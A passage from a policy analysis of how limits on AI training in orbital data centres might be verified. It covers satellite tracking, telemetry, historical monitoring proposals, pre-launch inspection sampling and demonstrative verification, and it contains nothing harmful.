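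Tracking is good at showing that something has happened in orbit and poor at explaining why. When a satellite manoeuvres, most networks lose it for a time. In the highest orbits it can take hours or days to find it again, according to Patton and Podvig, in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a UNIDIR report of 2025. The following table combines this point with the Dutch study's findings:

| What a verifier might ask | What tracking can establish |
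|---|---|
| Where is the satellite? | Its position and path, if sensors see it often enough |
| Has it manoeuvred? | Usually, though trackers may lose it for a while |
| Has another spacecraft come close? | Yes, to within a few hundred metres |
| Has another spacecraft moved it? | Yes, from the paths of both |
| Has it broken up? | Yes, if the pieces are large enough; in low orbits, several centimetres |
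| Has someone jammed or hacked it? | No |
| What is it for? | Only what its behaviour suggests |

For the 139 satellites, tracking could partly replace the seals and cameras that inspectors use on the ground. If someone sent a spacecraft to replace the chips, trackers would have a good chance of seeing it arrive. They could also record when a satellite fell back into the atmosphere, so that its chips could be listed as destroyed in a register.

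Tracking would not reveal a change in a satellite's software. The Netherlands Space Office says tracking cannot detect hacking because hacking leaves a satellite's path unchanged. A new program from the operator would also leave the path unchanged. The 139 satellites could switch from answering questions to training a model without moving. Infrared readings might show that a satellite was running, but not which of the two jobs it was doing.

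Radio signals are slightly more promising, because operators have to communicate with satellites from a distance. Satellites send them telemetry, as missiles do in flight tests. Gleason, writing for the Aerospace Corporation in 2024, suggests that a future treaty on space weapons might prohibit encrypting some of this telemetry, much as START I did for missiles. Unencrypted telemetry might help show that a satellite was behaving as declared, but it would come from the operator's own equipment, and nobody has shown that it could distinguish training from other work. Data-protection advocates want stronger encryption for customers' data, and *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) urges the data's owners to demand it for satellite transmissions.

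### Whose measurements count

Few states can track satellites well enough to check a rival's claims. The US military tracks more than 23,000 objects larger than 10 cm and publishes most of their orbits, but it withholds information about some of its own military satellites. China and Russia have their own tracking networks. The European Union's programme, which combines sensors from 15 countries, does not publish its full catalogue.

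Governments hold back the raw measurements because these would reveal how good their sensors are, which can make an accusation hard to support. The Netherlands Space Office warns that other states cannot check a claim about a satellite's position without knowing the margin of error and which sensor made the observation. It suggests an independent organisation with access to the various databases. The sensor network for the nuclear test ban already works this way for explosions.

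Large constellations make it harder to establish each satellite's exact path and function, as Azcárate Ortega and colleagues observed in 2023. LaRivee and Petit put the number of satellites in orbit at nearly 18,000, so adding a million Starmind satellites would increase it more than 50-fold.

Gleason is more hopeful, and argues that new American sensors, commercial trackers and AI analysis could make a treaty on space weapons verifiable. Gleason cites US officials who said in July 2020 that they had seen Russia test a weapon in orbit, referring to a satellite that had fired a projectile. This is good evidence that observers can recognise some weapons by their behaviour, but training a model involves no behaviour that a telescope or radar could see.

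Gleason also lists four ways to tell a military technology from a civilian one: its physical properties, how it is developed, how it is used, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. The speed of conversion is the main difficulty with AI chips, since an operator could switch them from permitted work to forbidden training in minutes.

### Three proposals that failed

Governments have proposed international bodies for this kind of monitoring several times. In 1978 France suggested an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which would have used satellites to check arms control agreements and watch crises on Earth. A UN group of experts concluded in 1981 that the agency was technically feasible. But the United States and the Soviet Union then owned nearly all such satellites, and they would not support an agency that would have ended their near-monopoly on the evidence.

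PAXSAT, a Canadian concept from the 1980s, came closer to addressing the problem of satellites with unknown contents. A small group of satellites would have approached others and used several sensors to work out what those satellites were for. Canadian studies concluded that the idea was feasible with existing civilian technology. PAXSAT was meant to verify a treaty on space weapons, but governments never agreed on one. Its task would also have been easier than verifying AI training, because a satellite's antennas, cameras and fuel tanks offer clues to its function, while chips look the same whether or not they are training.

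In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an International Space Inspectorate to check satellites before launch and confirm that they carried no weapons of any kind. A ban on weapons in orbit needed American agreement, but the United States, which was then developing missile defences that it hoped to place there, did not accept the proposal.

In Gleason's view, politics did more than technical difficulty to defeat space arms control during the Cold War. In the 1978 and 1979 talks on anti-satellite weapons, the two sides disagreed over what counted as a weapon, and the Soviet side wanted to include the American space shuttle because its robotic arm could seize satellites. But negotiators were still discussing verifiable limits when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the talks. The Reagan administration later rejected limits on anti-satellite weapons mainly to protect its plans for missile defence,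 while telling the public that verification was the obstacle.

Su gives more weight to verification. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against weapons in space, and they revised it in 2014. Both versions left verification for a later protocol. The United States objected that nobody could verify such a treaty. Russia and China acknowledged the difficulty but did not think it should delay an agreement.

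These accounts are compatible. Verification was difficult, so governments that had other motives for refusing could cite the difficulty in public as a respectable reason. The United States and China could both do the same to avoid a limit on AI training in orbit, and on present evidence such a limit would be difficult to verify.

### Inspection before launch

If nobody can visit a satellite after launch, inspectors can only examine it beforehand. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Inspectors could check payloads for nuclear weapons, interview staff or measure a rocket to estimate how much it could carry. In the most ambitious version, they would follow a spacecraft from the factory through testing to the launch site, and then track it in orbit. Russia and China already notify each other of certain missile and space launches, so there is some precedent for giving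 a rival advance notice.

Patton and Podvig report that specialists have considered such inspections both impractical and ineffective. Their reasons were about weapons, and they apply unevenly to AI chips:

- **Speed.** Companies now build satellites quickly and mount them on rockets shortly before launch, which leaves little time for inspectors.
- **Secrecy.** An inspection might reveal sensitive details of the design. A company or armed force that refused to open its data centre on the ground would probably object to this too.
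- **Disguise.** A laser weapon might look like a communications terminal. Chips are less ambiguous, because inspectors could count them and check their type.
- **Change of function.** A satellite can do one thing when inspectors see it and another in orbit. This is the most serious objection for AI, since the same chips can run a finished model or train a new one.

Speed would be a severe problem for Starmind. If SpaceX kept exactly to the FCC's schedule and launched all one million satellites, half of them would go up between November 2038 and November 2040, at a rate of about 685 a day. Inspectors could not examine each one closely, but they might not need to. Suppose that someone had tampered with 139 of the satellites. If inspectors chose a fraction *f* of all satellites at random, the chance of including at least one of the 139 would be

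1 − (1 − f)¹³⁹

To make that chance 95%, inspectors would have to examine about 2.1% of the satellites, or roughly 15 a day at the fastest rate. This would be a large but not absurd programme. It would fail if the inspectors could not recognise the tampering, and it would protect less if a state needed fewer satellites to break the limit.

A data centre of 139 satellites, launched on its own, would be simpler to inspect. Three or four Starship flights could carry it, so inspectors would have few launches to attend and could examine every satellite. They could count the chips, compare them with the register and look for signs of tampering. Once counted, the chips would no longer be among those unaccounted for on the ground.

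The verifier would then have to match each inspected satellite with an object in orbit. This is difficult when one rocket releases many satellites at once, though Patton and Podvig note that orbital data from the operator would help. Once the verifier had reliably matched a satellite, it could be fairly confident that the hardware was still what the inspectors had seen. It would still depend on remote attestation to check the software.

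States may refuse to allow inspections before launch. Gleason associates inspections of satellite factories and launch sites with the most optimistic assumptions about trust, and Su thinks space powers are unlikely to accept them because their programmes are so secret. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues would treat on-site activities as a last step in verification. For orbital data centres, inspection would have to come first, because inspectors could not examine the hardware after launch if tracking raised a suspicion.

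### Demonstrating compliance without a treaty

Patton and Podvig propose "demonstrative verification" for governments that cannot agree on inspections. A state would announce a limit on its own activities, publish a detailed procedure for proving that it is keeping to it, and carry out the procedure where outsiders can watch. Commercial satellites and other public tools would provide the evidence, so other governments would not need to take part.

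Their clearest example concerns missile silos. Suppose that a state has 300 silos and promises to keep 200 of them empty. It would:

1. Publish the locations of all 300 silos.
2. Make a secret list of the 200 empty ones and publish a hash of each entry, which fixes the list without revealing it.
3. Use a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery draw, to choose a silo from the list every six months.
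4. Reveal the chosen entry, open the silo the next day and let satellites photograph it.

If the state secretly kept missiles in 150 silos instead of 100, at least 50 of the 200 entries on its list would be false. Each demonstration would then have a 25% chance of exposing the violation. The chance would rise to 68% over two years, or four demonstrations, and to 94% over five years, unless the state kept moving missiles between silos. Patton and Podvig think movement on that scale would probably be noticed.

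The silo procedure works because observers can see whether a silo is empty. For satellites, Patton and Podvig suggest two weaker measures. A state could describe a satellite's mission, perhaps with pictures or a diagram, and declare that it does not threaten others. It could also publish accurate orbital data and announce manoeuvres in advance, so that independent observers could check the satellite's movements. Starlink and another American company, Planet, already publish their satellites' orbits. Patton and Podvig propose an experiment in which a company would release such data and researchers would compare it with US military tracking and independent observations.

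They concede that verifying a state's description of its satellite is virtually impossible for outsiders, but regard the state's willingness to give one as fairly strong evidence of harmless intentions. That may be true of a satellite that has aroused suspicion by flying close to another. The argument is less convincing for AI training, where a false description would be easy to give and a forbidden model might be worth billions.

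An operator could use demonstrative verification to show that it had 139 satellites and had not moved them or docked anything to them, but the published procedures would not let it show that the satellites were not training a model. A state can open a silo to show publicly that there is no missile inside, but nobody has devised a comparable way to show publicly that a computation is not running.

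### What has been written about AI in orbit

Very little published work deals directly with verifying AI computing in orbit. Space-security studies focus on weapons, debris and dangerous manoeuvres. Most commentary on orbital data centres comes from lawyers and policy analysts, who worry mainly about privacy, ownership and liability.

LaRivee and Petit report that Starcloud trained a language model in orbit in late 2025. They recommend closer scrutiny of foreign investment in space companies, new laws to protect American data, and international discussions of who governs it. They do not discuss how to check what an orbital data centre is computing.

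National Law Review addresses the problem more directly, noting that auditors cannot reach the hardware, watch it in operation or confirm that an operator has deleted data. It calls for standards for remote attestation, certification before launch, incident reporting, and an international body with which operators would register their AI systems' capabilities and sources of training data. It expects competition to make coordination much harder after 18 to 24 months, which is late 2027 or early 2028 counting from March 2026. But it does not specify what a chip would attest to, what certifiers would examine or how a rival state could trust the results. It also assumes that operators cannot easily update an AI system in orbit, but they can send new software to a satellite by radio, which makes an inspection before launch much less informative.

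JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary by Vishal Sharma, likewise starts from the fact that a regulator cannot board an orbital server. Sharma wants international law to require cryptographically secured "observer algorithms", built into the hardware, that would continuously prove that the operator was obeying privacy laws on Earth. This resembles some proposals for on-chip controls, but Sharma gives no design for the algorithms and does not discuss counting FLOP. The commentary also does not explain how a foreign government could check before launch that the hardware contained the algorithms it had agreed to.
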